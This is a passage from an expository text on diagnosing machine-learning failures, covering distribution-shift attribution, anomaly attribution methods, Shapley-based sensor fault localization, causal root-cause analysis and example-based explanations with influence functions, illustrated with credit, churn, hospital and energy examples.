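1. The "where" test starts from the hypothesis that no sufficiently large group has lost more than τ through covariate shift. A parallel test covers concept shift. Rejecting the hypothesis means that at least one group has a problem.
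2. The "how" test starts from the hypothesis that a shift in a few chosen features accounts for the losses in every group to within τ. If the data do not contradict this, SHIFT flags those features as a possible explanation.

The second test flags a feature as a possible explanation when the evidence against it is weak, so with a small dataset it can flag many wrong explanations. With enough data, it flags the true explanation at least 95 per cent of the time if that explanation is among the candidates, but it may flag false ones too. Singh and colleagues expect an expert to check the flagged features.

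In a simulation where two inputs shifted but the model used only one of them, SHIFT correctly flagged only that one, while the KS test and the conditional test by Kulinski and colleagues flagged both. SHIFT was also better than MMD at detecting shifts confined to a small group. It found a covariate shift in 94 per cent of simulated datasets, compared with 46 per cent for MMD. For a concept shift, the rates were 56 per cent for SHIFT and 6 per cent for MMD.

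The most convincing result comes from another hospital readmission model, which lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. SHIFT found a group, about 42 per cent of the new patients, whose accuracy had fallen by 15.4 points. The top feature for both covariate and concept shift was the number of emergency visits. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant loss in any group. This result doesn't show how much of the 15.4-point loss was recovered, but the researchers found and corrected a specific fault, which few other studies of drift have done.

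The cause an analysis identifies can depend on how the team sets up the candidate causes. Feng and colleagues and, later, Singh and colleagues both studied models that predict public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues' analysis ranked income first, while Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, flagged demographic features. The models and data samples differed, but so did the candidates. Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as background variables, which cannot get individual scores, so their method could not have ranked any of them first.

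### Correcting the old model with a few features

Concept shift is also the target of SGShift, which Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, base on a simple idea. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed for only a few features, a small correction that uses those features should repair the old model. SGShift keeps the old model's score h(x) fixed and adds a correction:

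new score = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ.

It chooses the coefficients that minimise the loss on labelled current data plus a penalty, λ(|δ₁| + … + |δₚ|), which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The features with non-zero coefficients are the proposed explanation. In the recession example, the default rate among applicants with a high debt ratio rose from 20 to 40 per cent. On the log-odds scale that many credit models use, this is an increase of 0.98, so the ideal correction adds 0.98 for a high debt ratio and nothing for other features.

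The penalty can still select the wrong features, especially when features are correlated. A version called SGShift-K therefore adds a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The copy has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. SGShift-K selects a real feature only if it is clearly more useful than its copy.

Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on three medical datasets with simulated labels, so they knew which features' relation to the label had changed. The table gives the range of AUROCs for ranking those features above the others. The SHAP comparison trains a separate model on each dataset and ranks features by the change in their SHAP values. WhyShift also trains two models, then fits a decision tree to the differences between their predictions.

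| Method | Few features changed | Most features changed |
|---|---|---|
| SGShift-K | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| SGShift | 0.79 to 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| Change in SHAP values | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| WhyShift | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.52 to 0.74 |

SGShift-K did best throughout, even when most features had changed, which violates the method's assumption. On one dataset it found more than half of the changed features from only 100 current cases, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The test suited SGShift because the researchers created each shift by altering the scores in much the same way that SGShift corrects them.

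On the original labels, a correction using less than a third of the features recovered 90 per cent of the lost performance. Reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15 per cent. For a model of COVID-19 hospitalisation, the top correction reduced the weight on respiratory failure after the Omicron variant arrived, which fits the medical evidence that Omicron infects the lungs less readily. But Lyu and colleagues warn that SGShift tests for differences in prediction and does not identify direct causes. A correction that restores accuracy shows that the relation between the recorded inputs and the labels has changed, but this may be because the data were recorded differently.

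### The failed join

Leest and colleagues describe a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Its pipeline counts each user's recent listening by joining the table of users to a table of events. One month, recorded activity falls sharply. Users may be listening less, or the join may have failed for some of them, in which case the pipeline fills in zero.

Suppose the model predicts that every inactive user will leave. Usually 20 per cent of users are inactive, but the records now show 60 per cent. Listening could really have fallen, or the join could have failed for a random half of all users. The performance measure is F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct predictions that a user will leave, FP counts false alarms and FN counts missed departures.

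| Per 1,000 users | Reference | Real fall in activity | Failed join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as inactive | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, leave | 120 | 360 | 140 |
| Recorded as active | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, leave | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The recorded activity is identical in the last two columns, so every drift score is too. Yet F1 rises slightly when activity really falls and almost halves when the join fails. After a real fall, the model is working well but the service might need to win back its users, whereas a failed join requires an engineer to fix the pipeline.

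*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can determine a model's accuracy on new data without labels or assumptions about the shift, because the same inputs could relate to the labels in different ways. Any method that estimates accuracy correctly under covariate shift will be wrong under some other kind of shift.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the current ones. Here it triples the weight of inactive users, 60 per cent of whom leave, and estimates an F1 of 0.73 whether activity has really fallen or a join has failed. The estimate is correct after a real fall but wrong after a failed join, because most of the users with zero recorded activity are then still listening and few of them will leave.

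Optimal transport, the matching method behind XPE, relies on the opposite assumption, that reference users keep their old labels after the shift. This is true when a join fails, so the method's estimate in the example is 0.37. But people who really stop listening become more likely to leave, and the old labels don't reflect that.

Leest and colleagues measured these errors on a real churn dataset. They simulated a change in behaviour by adding low-activity users, and a failed join by setting activity to zero for half the rows. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated F1 over 30 repetitions.

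| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held. When it didn't, or when both changes happened together, the team would have done better to assume that F1 had stayed the same.

Labels only partly solve the problem. After a real fall in activity, 60 per cent of users recorded as inactive still leave, as before, but after the failed join only 23 per cent do. DISDE would report this drop as concept shift, and SGShift would probably select activity and reduce its weight. Both results would accurately describe the recorded data. However, the same 23 per cent could arise if the service had introduced annual contracts that keep inactive users subscribed. A team that applied SGShift's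 correction after a failed join would recover some accuracy but leave the join broken, and its model would be wrong once somebody fixed the join. The emergency-visit count in the SHIFT study caused the same confusion, which the researchers resolved by inspecting how each hospital extracted the data.

Records from the pipeline can do this routinely. If the software records whether the join succeeded for each user, the team can look only at the rows where it did. In the example, 20 per cent of those users are inactive, the same as in the reference data, so behaviour hasn't changed. This works if the join fails at random, but if it fails mainly for new users, say, the remaining rows no longer represent everybody. Other useful records include the age of the stored activity data and the version of the code that processed each row.

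The team can then reproduce the fault on labelled reference data. It sets activity to zero for half of the reference users, runs the model and compares the predictions with the known labels, which gives the correct F1 of 0.37. If the population has changed, the team also reweights the reference users, using only data that the fault did not affect. On the churn dataset with missing-data faults, this combination had an average F1 error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. But for loan defaults with the same kind of fault, assuming that F1 had not changed was slightly more accurate.

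Running the test again with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would improve performance. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, a join failed for many users in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little, and a wrong payment code mattered more. By week 12, replacing stale activity data would have lowered F1. These tests work only if somebody recorded the relevant step, and the main experiments were run as if the team had identified every fault. The combined estimate also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled for reasons missing from the available records.

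### From an error rate to one error

Attributing part of a fall in accuracy to a cause doesn't explain why an individual prediction was wrong. In the credit example, the larger number of students accounts for 3.85 points of the rise in the error rate. But the model gives each student the same score as it would have before, and having more students doesn't by itself make that score more likely to be wrong.

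The recession made predictions about individual students less reliable, raising the error rate from 40 to 50 per cent. This increase accounts for only a fifth of the current errors. The loan officer cannot use the method to determine whether a particular error belongs to that fifth or would have happened anyway.

An engineer can test whether the failed join caused an error by finding a user whose join failed, restoring the true listening count and running the model again. If the prediction changes from "leave" to "stay", and the user did in fact stay, the failed join explains that error by Woodward's standard. The evidence comes from the user's record and the new run of the model, and the drift score only prompted the investigation.

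This still doesn't explain how the model turned a listening count of zero into a prediction. The causal shares, SHIFT and SGShift all use a model's inputs, its outputs and the correct labels, so two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal steps would get the same results.

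## Do anomaly attributions show why a prediction missed?

The engineer could explain an error by restoring one user's listening count because they already suspected the join. Without a suspected cause, an engineer would benefit from a method that ranks the inputs responsible for a bad prediction. Anomaly attribution divides responsibility for an anomaly among the input features, but it may not meet this need. An anomaly can be an unusual input or an outcome far from the prediction, and many tools give the same attribution whatever the outcome was.

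### Three numbers to divide

Suppose a model forecasts an office building's electricity use from the weather and the time. One day it predicts 300 kilowatt-hours, but the building uses 420. A dashboard could divide any of three numbers among the inputs.

| Number | That day | What the attribution would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score of the inputs | Higher than on 98% of days | Why the detector flagged the day |
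| Prediction | 300 | Why the model predicted 300 rather than a typical value |
| Gap between outcome and prediction | 120 | Why the forecast missed |

If humidity was at a record high and the model ignores humidity, then humidity should account for most of the anomaly score and none of the prediction. It might still explain why the prediction missed, because humid weather makes air conditioners work harder and the model doesn't take that into account. An input can also be unusual without explaining the miss. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) examined the California district whose house prices fitted a model's prediction worst. Its households were unusually large, but household size had almost no relation to prices, and every method that used the model gave household size a score near zero.

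Explaining why a prediction missed requires an observed outcome. The bank has no outcome for an applicant it refused, so the anomaly attribution on the loan officer's screen can only be about the applicant's details.

### Detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

An attribution of the anomaly score explains how the detector reached that score, and the detector may flag the right case for the wrong reason. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's gestures. They tested three kinds of detector on photographs of manufactured goods in which people had marked the pixels showing each defect.

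A kernel density estimator scores an image by its distance from the training images. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the image, and its score is the reconstruction error. A deep one-class detector measures how far the image's representation is from a central point. For each detector, the researchers computed a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the score. They compared it with the marked defect using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The table shows one of the three worst cases for each detector.

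| Detector | Product and defect | AUROC | Match with defect | What one heatmap highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood with small holes | 0.95 | 0.32 | The grain |
| Autoencoder | Bottle with dirt in the centre | 0.95 | 0.26 | Fine details near the rim |
| Deep one-class | Open zipper | 0.92 | 0.18 | The edge of the fabric |

Cosine similarity is a strict measure, since a heatmap that covered exactly half of a defect and nothing else would score only 0.71. But if a defect fills a tenth of the picture, a uniform heatmap, which highlights every pixel equally, scores 0.32, so the match for wood is no better than a uniform heatmap might get.

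Kauffmann and colleagues blame the structure of the detectors more than the data. In images with many pixels, the distances between pairs of images are all similar, and the kernel density score is then approximately

score ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant,

where x̄ is the average training image. Wood grain differs from the average across the whole picture, so it outweighs a few small holes. More training images would not change this. Averaging the three detectors' scores reduced the problem, though the deep detector still had the highest AUROC.

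Training data can lead an anomaly detector to respond to the wrong feature. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a detector trained to treat horses as anomalies. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a watermark in the corner, and on some of them the detector responded to the watermark instead of the horse.

A heatmap shows where a detector responded but not what it responded to. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026) give the example of a detector for which pink digits and the digit one in any colour are normal. A green seven is therefore anomalous, but a heatmap that highlights the seven doesn't separate its colour from its shape. Their method generates altered images that the detector accepts as normal, changing the original as little as possible. The green seven could become a pink seven or a green digit one. This meets Woodward's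 standard for explaining the detector, because it shows what would have changed the score. The method has also exposed detectors that flagged portraits because of skin tone or background. The generated images are less reliable for weaker detectors, and some change both colour and shape when changing one would have been enough.

### The same attribution for every outcome

Explaining the forecasting model requires a different attribution, and the usual choices are SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x⁰ to its actual value x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

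IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line.

Suppose the model is f = 2a + b, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The prediction is 3, and the scores are 2 for a and 1 for b. These scores are the same whether the observed outcome was 3, which makes the prediction exactly right, or 10, which makes it 7 too low.

Idé and Abe prove that all three methods give the same attributions for the gap, f(x) − y, as for the prediction, f(x). Integrated gradients uses the derivative with respect to each input xᵢ, and the observed outcome y drops out because it does not depend on the inputs. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs, and subtracting y from both leaves each difference unchanged. LIME fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to the model's outputs near the input and uses the slopes as the attribution. Subtracting y from all of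 those outputs shifts the line without changing its slopes.

In one demonstration, two cases had the same inputs and a prediction of 0, but the outcome was +1 in one and −1 in the other. The three existing methods gave both cases the same attributions, although the model had erred in opposite directions.

The proof depends on y simply being subtracted in the gap, so the theorem doesn't apply to attributions of a loss such as the squared error, as Decker and colleagues use in XPE. In the example with an outcome of 10, the squared error is 100 at the baseline and 49 at the actual input, and the Shapley values are −34 for a and −17 for b. With an outcome of 3 they are −6 and −3, so they do depend on the outcome. The negative signs correctly show that both inputs moved the prediction from the baseline of 0 towards the outcome, but they don't explain why the prediction was 7 too low when the outcome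 was 10.

### Changing the inputs until the outcome fits

Idé and Abe's alternative is likelihood compensation, which Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, introduced. It starts from the observed outcome and looks for a small change to the inputs, δ, that would have made this outcome likely according to the model. It chooses δ to minimise

[y − f(x + δ)]² / 2σ² + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|.

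The first term is small when the model's prediction for the changed input is close to the outcome, relative to the model's typical squared error σ². The λ term penalises large changes, and the ν term sets most small changes to exactly zero. The method only needs to run the model on new inputs, so it works without the training data or access to the model's internals.

In the example, an outcome of 10 requires 2δₐ + δ_b = 7. The shortest change that achieves this is

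δ = 7 × (2, 1) / (2² + 1²) = (2.8, 1.4).

The outcome would have fitted the model if a had been 3.8 and b 2.4. The scores are (0, 0) for an outcome of 3 and (−2.8, −1.4) for an outcome of −4. Unlike the usual attributions, these scores depend on the size and direction of the error.

The attributions also depend on how we measure the size of a change. If we minimise the sum of the absolute changes instead of the length, the answer is (3.5, 0), and b gets no responsibility. Recording b in tenths would also shift nearly all of the responsibility to a, because b would then have to change by a much larger number to have the same effect. Idé and Abe advise users to put all inputs on the same scale first, and leave them to choose ν by hand.

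In this linear example, a gets twice the score of b whatever the outcome, just as it does with integrated gradients. Likelihood compensation adds the size and direction of the change but does not alter the ranking. Results on real data were similar. Idé and Abe took the five most anomalous cases in each of three datasets and compared each method's top quarter of features. LIME shared 80 to 100 per cent of its top features with likelihood compensation, and the Shapley value shared 67 to 80 per cent. Ranking inputs by how unusual they were gave only 20 to 30 per cent overlap. A team that only wants a list of features to check may therefore get a similar list from LIME.

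The direction of an attribution can still be informative. For one area in a Boston housing dataset, LIME gave the number of rooms a positive score because more rooms generally mean a higher price. Likelihood compensation gave it a negative score, meaning the homes had slightly too many rooms for their low price.

### A forecast that missed a holiday

Idé and Abe also applied the method to an office building in India. A commercial tool predicted the building's electricity use from 12 weather and time inputs, and the researchers could not see inside the tool or obtain its training data. They first interviewed 10 professionals about what kind of explanation would be most useful. The professionals prioritized a measure of uncertainty in the forecasts and a diagnosis of past anomalies.

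In a month of hourly data, a building's electricity use was far from the model's prediction on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. The researchers computed one set of likelihood compensation scores for each day. Around 19 October, the time of day and the inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays had the highest scores, meaning that the electricity use would have fitted the model better if the day had been at the weekend. Both 2 October and 19 October were national holidays. The model had no information about holidays, so the building's equipment was probably fine.

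LIME's scores followed the same weekly pattern throughout the month, and the measure of how unusual each input was mostly reflected changes in the weather. According to Idé and Abe, the professionals "highly appreciated" the new method's results, and IBM has since included the method in a product. The feedback was informal, though, and the researchers did not test whether the new method's scores led people to the right cause more often or faster than other methods did.

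The scores also did not identify the holiday, which was not among the inputs. They showed that a weekday had looked like a weekend, and people worked out the reason from a calendar. This was necessary because likelihood compensation measures everything against the model's own predictions. When f = 2a + b predicts 3 and the outcome is 10, at least three things could have happened:

- a was really 4.5, but a faulty sensor recorded 1.
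- The true relation is 9a + b, so the inputs were correct and the model was wrong.
- The true outcome was 3, and somebody recorded it as 10.

The scores are (2.8, 1.4) in each case. Idé and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that without access to the model or its training data, it is hard to distinguish a poor model from an unusual case. An engineer who treats the scores as a diagnosis could replace a working sensor when the model needs retraining.

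### Blaming a healthy sensor

Sometimes the team already knows that an input is faulty and only needs to find out which one. Researchers have proposed using Shapley values to locate a broken or hacked sensor. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, tested this with a simple measure of rarity. For any set of sensors S, let

v(S) = −ln p(readings of S),

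where p is the probability density of those readings when every sensor is working. Rare readings get a high score. With two sensors, the Shapley value of sensor 1 is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) + v(1, 2) − v(2)].

If the readings are independent, v(1, 2) = v(1) + v(2), so φ₁ = v(1). Blum and colleagues prove the same result for any number of independent sensors. The Shapley calculation then gives the same result as checking each sensor separately, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

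Correlated sensors are more of a problem. Suppose two sensors normally have a correlation of 0.8. Sensor 1 is healthy and its reading is exactly average, while a fault has made sensor 2 read t standard deviations too high. Leaving out constants, the scores are

v(1) = 0, v(2) = 0.50t², v(1, 2) = 1.39t².

The Shapley values are therefore 0.44t² for the healthy sensor and 0.94t² for the faulty one. The healthy sensor's reading is normal, but the two readings are very unlikely to occur together, and the Shapley values divide responsibility for this mismatch between the sensors. As the fault grows, the healthy sensor's score will eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

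Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8. As the fault in sensor 2 grew, the probability that the Shapley test flagged sensor 1, which was healthy, approached 1. A test using only v(1) had a constant and much lower false alarm rate, because a fault in sensor 2 doesn't affect the reading of sensor 1.

The faulty sensor has the higher Shapley value in this example, so a team that inspected the top-ranked sensor first would choose correctly. The error comes from testing each sensor's value against a threshold. Checking every sensor separately instead would miss the replayed readings that Kulinski and colleagues studied, because those readings look normal on their own.

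In a follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) gave the test more information. They replaced rarity with the log of the ratio of the readings' probability under a known type of attack to their normal probability. They attacked only sensor 1 and measured how often each test was wrong about it. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, they report these error rates.

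| Correlation between sensors | Sensor 1's reading alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| −0.8 | 22.7% | 31.4% |

The paper concludes that the Shapley value is better than a single reading when the correlation is strongly positive and worse when it is strongly negative. But the Shapley figures cannot be right for the experiment described. Reversing the sign of sensor 2's readings turns a correlation of −0.8 into 0.8 without adding or removing any information, so the error rate should be the same for both correlations. The proof treats a coefficient as positive when it has the same sign as the correlation, which is wrong when the correlation is negative. The reported error rate of 3.1 per cent is also too low, because the best possible test using both readings would be wrong 10.6 per cent of the time. The paper's formula for the Shapley value implies an error rate of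 11.9 per cent for both correlations.

With that correction, the Shapley value does better than a single reading whether the correlation is positive or negative, because it uses the healthy sensor as a reference. This is consistent with the 2025 result, because the score in the follow-up already contained a description of the attack and which sensor it would affect, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector only measures how rare the readings are.

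### Tracing an outlier to its source

Unusual values can also spread from one variable to another. Heavy rain in the hills raises the river downstream, so a detector may flag both the rain and the river, although only the rain needs explaining. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) address this in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* by checking whether each value is surprising given its direct causes, which requires a known causal graph.

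Suppose rainfall has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some scale, and the river level equals the rainfall plus its own random variation, also with a standard deviation of 1. One day the rainfall is 5 and the level is 5.2. The outlier score of the level is

S = −ln P(a level at least this far from average).

That probability is normally 0.024 per cent, so the score is 8.3. If we hold rainfall at 5 and let only the river's own variation change, the probability is 42 per cent and the score is 0.9. The level was therefore quite ordinary for a day with so much rain. The full method makes this comparison for every combination of variables and averages the results into Shapley values.

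Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, apply the method to prediction errors. They add the model's error to the causal graph as another variable and estimate the graph from data, so the user doesn't have to supply one. In a simulation, they added a large disturbance to a variable X₁, which affected X₂, which in turn affected the outcome. Their method consistently identified X₁ as the source of the error. Likelihood compensation, LIME and three other methods almost never did, and mostly attributed the error to X₂.

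The comparison somewhat favours the causal method, because the test counted only the original disturbance as correct. The outcome depended directly on X₂, so X₂ is a reasonable place to look for a change that would correct the prediction. But an engineer who wants to prevent the next error needs to know about X₁.

Yokoyama and colleagues found that the method is less accurate when the disturbance is small relative to ordinary variation or when the disturbed variable has little effect on the outcome. In one test, where ordinary variation averaged 0.5, the method found the source 66 per cent of the time for a disturbance of 0.5 and 99 per cent of the time for one of 0.9. Adding as many as three wrong arrows to the causal graph hardly changed these results. However, they did not test missing or reversed arrows, and in the flu example reversing an arrow made one change look like two. The method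 also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones.

*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) notes that the version of the method Budhathoki and colleagues published in 2022 also assumes that the connections between variables still work as usual. This rules out faults like the failed join, which leaves the user's real listening normal but breaks its connection to the recorded listening. The 2023 paper extends the method to include faults in the connections, but it still needs the causal graph.

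Yokoyama and colleagues also studied a real forecasting model, which predicts the flow of water into the Taisetsu Dam in Japan one hour ahead. Its inputs include estimates of the water held in the soil at seven places. For the model's five largest errors, the causal method ranked two places upstream of the dam as most responsible, which fits a cause such as unexpected heavy rain. However, the same two places also came first in a simple ranking of how unusual each input was, and nobody had established the true causes of the errors. Even heavy rain would not fully explain the errors, because the model received hourly data from both places and it remains unclear why it did not predict the extra water.

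## Do the nearest training examples explain a prediction?

The loan officer's last panel shows the three past applicants most like the one the bank refused, two of whom defaulted. A typical credit model keeps only its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and does not look up past loans to make a prediction. The panel therefore does not show that the model refused the applicant because of those two defaults, though a reader could easily conclude this. Separate software selects the examples afterwards, and the selection depends on how it measures similarity.

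Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed using the model itself to measure similarity in a 1999 paper on medical systems, *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, give their measure as

distance(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where h(x) is the representation of x in the last hidden layer of a neural network, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. Two cases are close if the network has turned them into nearly the same numbers just before it produces its output.

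### Three applicants and two distances

Suppose a model rejects any applicant with a debt ratio above 45 per cent and does not use income. Its representation of an applicant is the debt ratio alone. The table compares a new applicant with two past ones, with income in thousands of pounds and the debt ratio in percentage points.

| | Income | Debt ratio | Outcome | Distance between inputs | Distance between representations |
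|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant | £30,000 | 50% | | | |
| Past applicant A | £30,000 | 40% | Repaid | 10 | 10 |
| Past applicant B | £42,000 | 50% | Defaulted | 12 | 0 |

The nearest example by input distance is A, who repaid, which would not normally be a reason for a refusal. The nearest by representation distance is B, who defaulted. Measuring income in tens of thousands of pounds would make B the nearest by input distance too, at 1.2, without any change to the applicants or the model.

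A different model might use only income. The input distances would still be 10 and 12, but the representation distances would be 0 for A and 12 for B. Like a per-feature shift score, input distance has the weakness of being the same for models that work differently.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tests for this weakness by ranking the training examples by similarity to a new case, once with a trained model and once with a model with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure does not reflect what the model has learned. Input distance always fails because it doesn't use the model, so the two rankings are identical. Distance in the last hidden layer passed, but distance across all hidden layers at once failed, with correlations above 0.7 between the two rankings on some datasets.

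Even within one network, an input's nearest neighbours depend on the layer used to find them. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) looked up the neighbours of a photograph of a blue car in different layers of an image classifier. In the earliest layers, the neighbours were mostly images with similar colours. In the middle layers, they were cars with a similar front, and in the deepest layers, some looked quite unlike the original but still had wheels. A panel that shows only one set of neighbours therefore omits several others that could equally be offered as explanations of the same prediction.

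The reader also has to guess what the examples have in common. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour matters when the model is using the shape.

### When the neighbours make the prediction

Some models use training examples directly to compute a prediction. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to a new case and predicts their most common label. Dong and colleagues combine this with a neural network in EBE-DNN. They train the network as usual, freeze it, and use it to compute a representation of every training image. For a new image, the method finds the training images with the closest representations, often ten, and takes a vote among their labels.

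If six of the ten neighbours are cats and four are dogs, the prediction is "cat". Relabelling two of the cats as dogs would change it to "dog", and we can work this out without retraining. The labels therefore meet Woodward's standard for explaining the vote. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes a related model that gives every training example a vote, with a weight that depends on its distance from the new case.

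This transparency need not reduce accuracy. On handwritten digits, EBE-DNN was more accurate than the original network whichever layer supplied the representations, with one exception. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it roughly matched the network with layer 16 or 19 but did much worse with layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes.

However, the neighbours explain the vote, not the original network's output. If the network would have predicted "truck" but the neighbours vote for "car", they cannot explain "truck". They also don't explain why the network represents these images similarly, which it learned to do from all 50,000 training images, not just the ten that vote.

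### Similarity and influence

For an ordinary model, we can ask instead which training examples affected the prediction. An example's influence is how much the prediction would change if we removed the example or changed its weight in training. The obvious way to measure it is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but doing this for each of 10,000 past loans means retraining 10,000 times.

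Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. If the model has n training examples, removing example z changes the loss on a new case z′ by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It measures how strongly, and in which direction, the example pulls on the parameters, and is close to zero if the model already fits the example well.
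- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more influence to an example that pulls in a direction where the other examples offer little resistance.
- ∇L(z′) measures how the loss on the new case responds to a change in the parameters.

A positive result means removing the example would increase the loss, so the example helped the model with this case. If we use the model's own prediction as the label, a positive result means removing the example would make the model less confident in that prediction, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains.

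A small example shows how much influence can differ from similarity. Suppose a bank's model predicts θx for each applicant, and the bank refuses anyone whose prediction is above zero. Least squares sets θ to Σxy / Σx², which is 1 for the three training examples below. A new applicant has x = 0.5, so the prediction is 0.5 and the bank refuses them.

| Training example | x | y | Distance from applicant | θ if we remove it | New prediction |
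|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Removing A, the nearest example, changes nothing, because the model already fits A exactly. Removing C, which is 11 times as far away, turns the refusal into an approval. A panel of nearest neighbours would show A and leave out C.

The influence formula correctly gives A an influence of zero, but it underestimates C's influence. With half the squared error as the loss, C's gradient is −6 and nH is 41, so the formula estimates that removing C would lower θ by only 0.15. With that change, the bank would still refuse the applicant. The formula assumes a small change, and removing C is a large one because C supplies most of the information that determines θ.

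The approximation is usually better when each example is a tiny part of the training data. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing influential images one at a time and retraining. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. For a small neural network, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

They also compared a support vector machine and a deep network that both correctly identified a fish in a photograph. In the support vector machine, training images with similar pixels had the most influence, and the fish among them mostly helped the prediction while the dogs mostly harmed it. In the deep network, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Nearest neighbours in pixel space would have been a reasonable guide to the support vector machine but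 a poor guide to the deep network.

### Tests that reward convincing examples

Hanawa and colleagues ran two further tests of similarity measures. The first checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same class as the model's prediction. For the second, they randomly merged a dataset's classes into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the new case. The table shows average success rates.

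| Measure | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in last hidden layer | 88% | 63% |
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |

The influence function did badly because a few training examples have very large gradients, and it ranked them at the top for many unrelated cases. Hanawa and colleagues recommend cosine similarity, which avoids this problem because it compares only the directions of the gradients.

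But these two tests measure how plausible the examples look, and an accurate account of a model can look implausible. If dog images really helped the network recognise a fish, a measure that revealed this would fail the same-class test.

The near-perfect score for cosine similarity is also weak evidence about the model. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the measure is the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the prediction errors. With only two classes, the second factor is 1 if the training label matches the predicted label and −1 if it doesn't. If all inputs are positive, as with pixel brightness, the top example must then have the predicted label. If a classifier mistook a cat for a dog, the top example would be labelled a dog, so it would support the wrong prediction as readily as a right one.

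Hanawa and colleagues worry that people will ignore an accurate model if its examples belong to a different class from the one it predicted. But an example that contradicts the prediction may be the most useful kind for someone trying to catch errors, and a measure that always selects supporting examples leaves it out.

The consistency and sufficiency measures from Dasgupta and colleagues check example-based explanations against the model's behaviour. Suppose past loan 17 is given as the explanation for ten applicants' decisions, and the model refuses eight of them and approves two. The consistency of that explanation is the probability that two of these applicants, drawn at random with replacement, got the same decision, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

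Sufficiency also requires a rule for when loan 17 applies to somebody else. The rule could require loan 17 to be that person's nearest example, but the officer cannot check this without searching all the past loans. It could instead require loan 17 to be within a fixed distance of that person, which is easier to check.

Neither measure helps if every applicant gets a different explanation. With 10,000 past loans, there are more than 160 billion sets of three, so the software may never show the same set twice. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation systems can then look identical on any finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. A bank could avoid this by choosing its examples from a short list of typical loans, but the examples would then resemble each applicant less closely.

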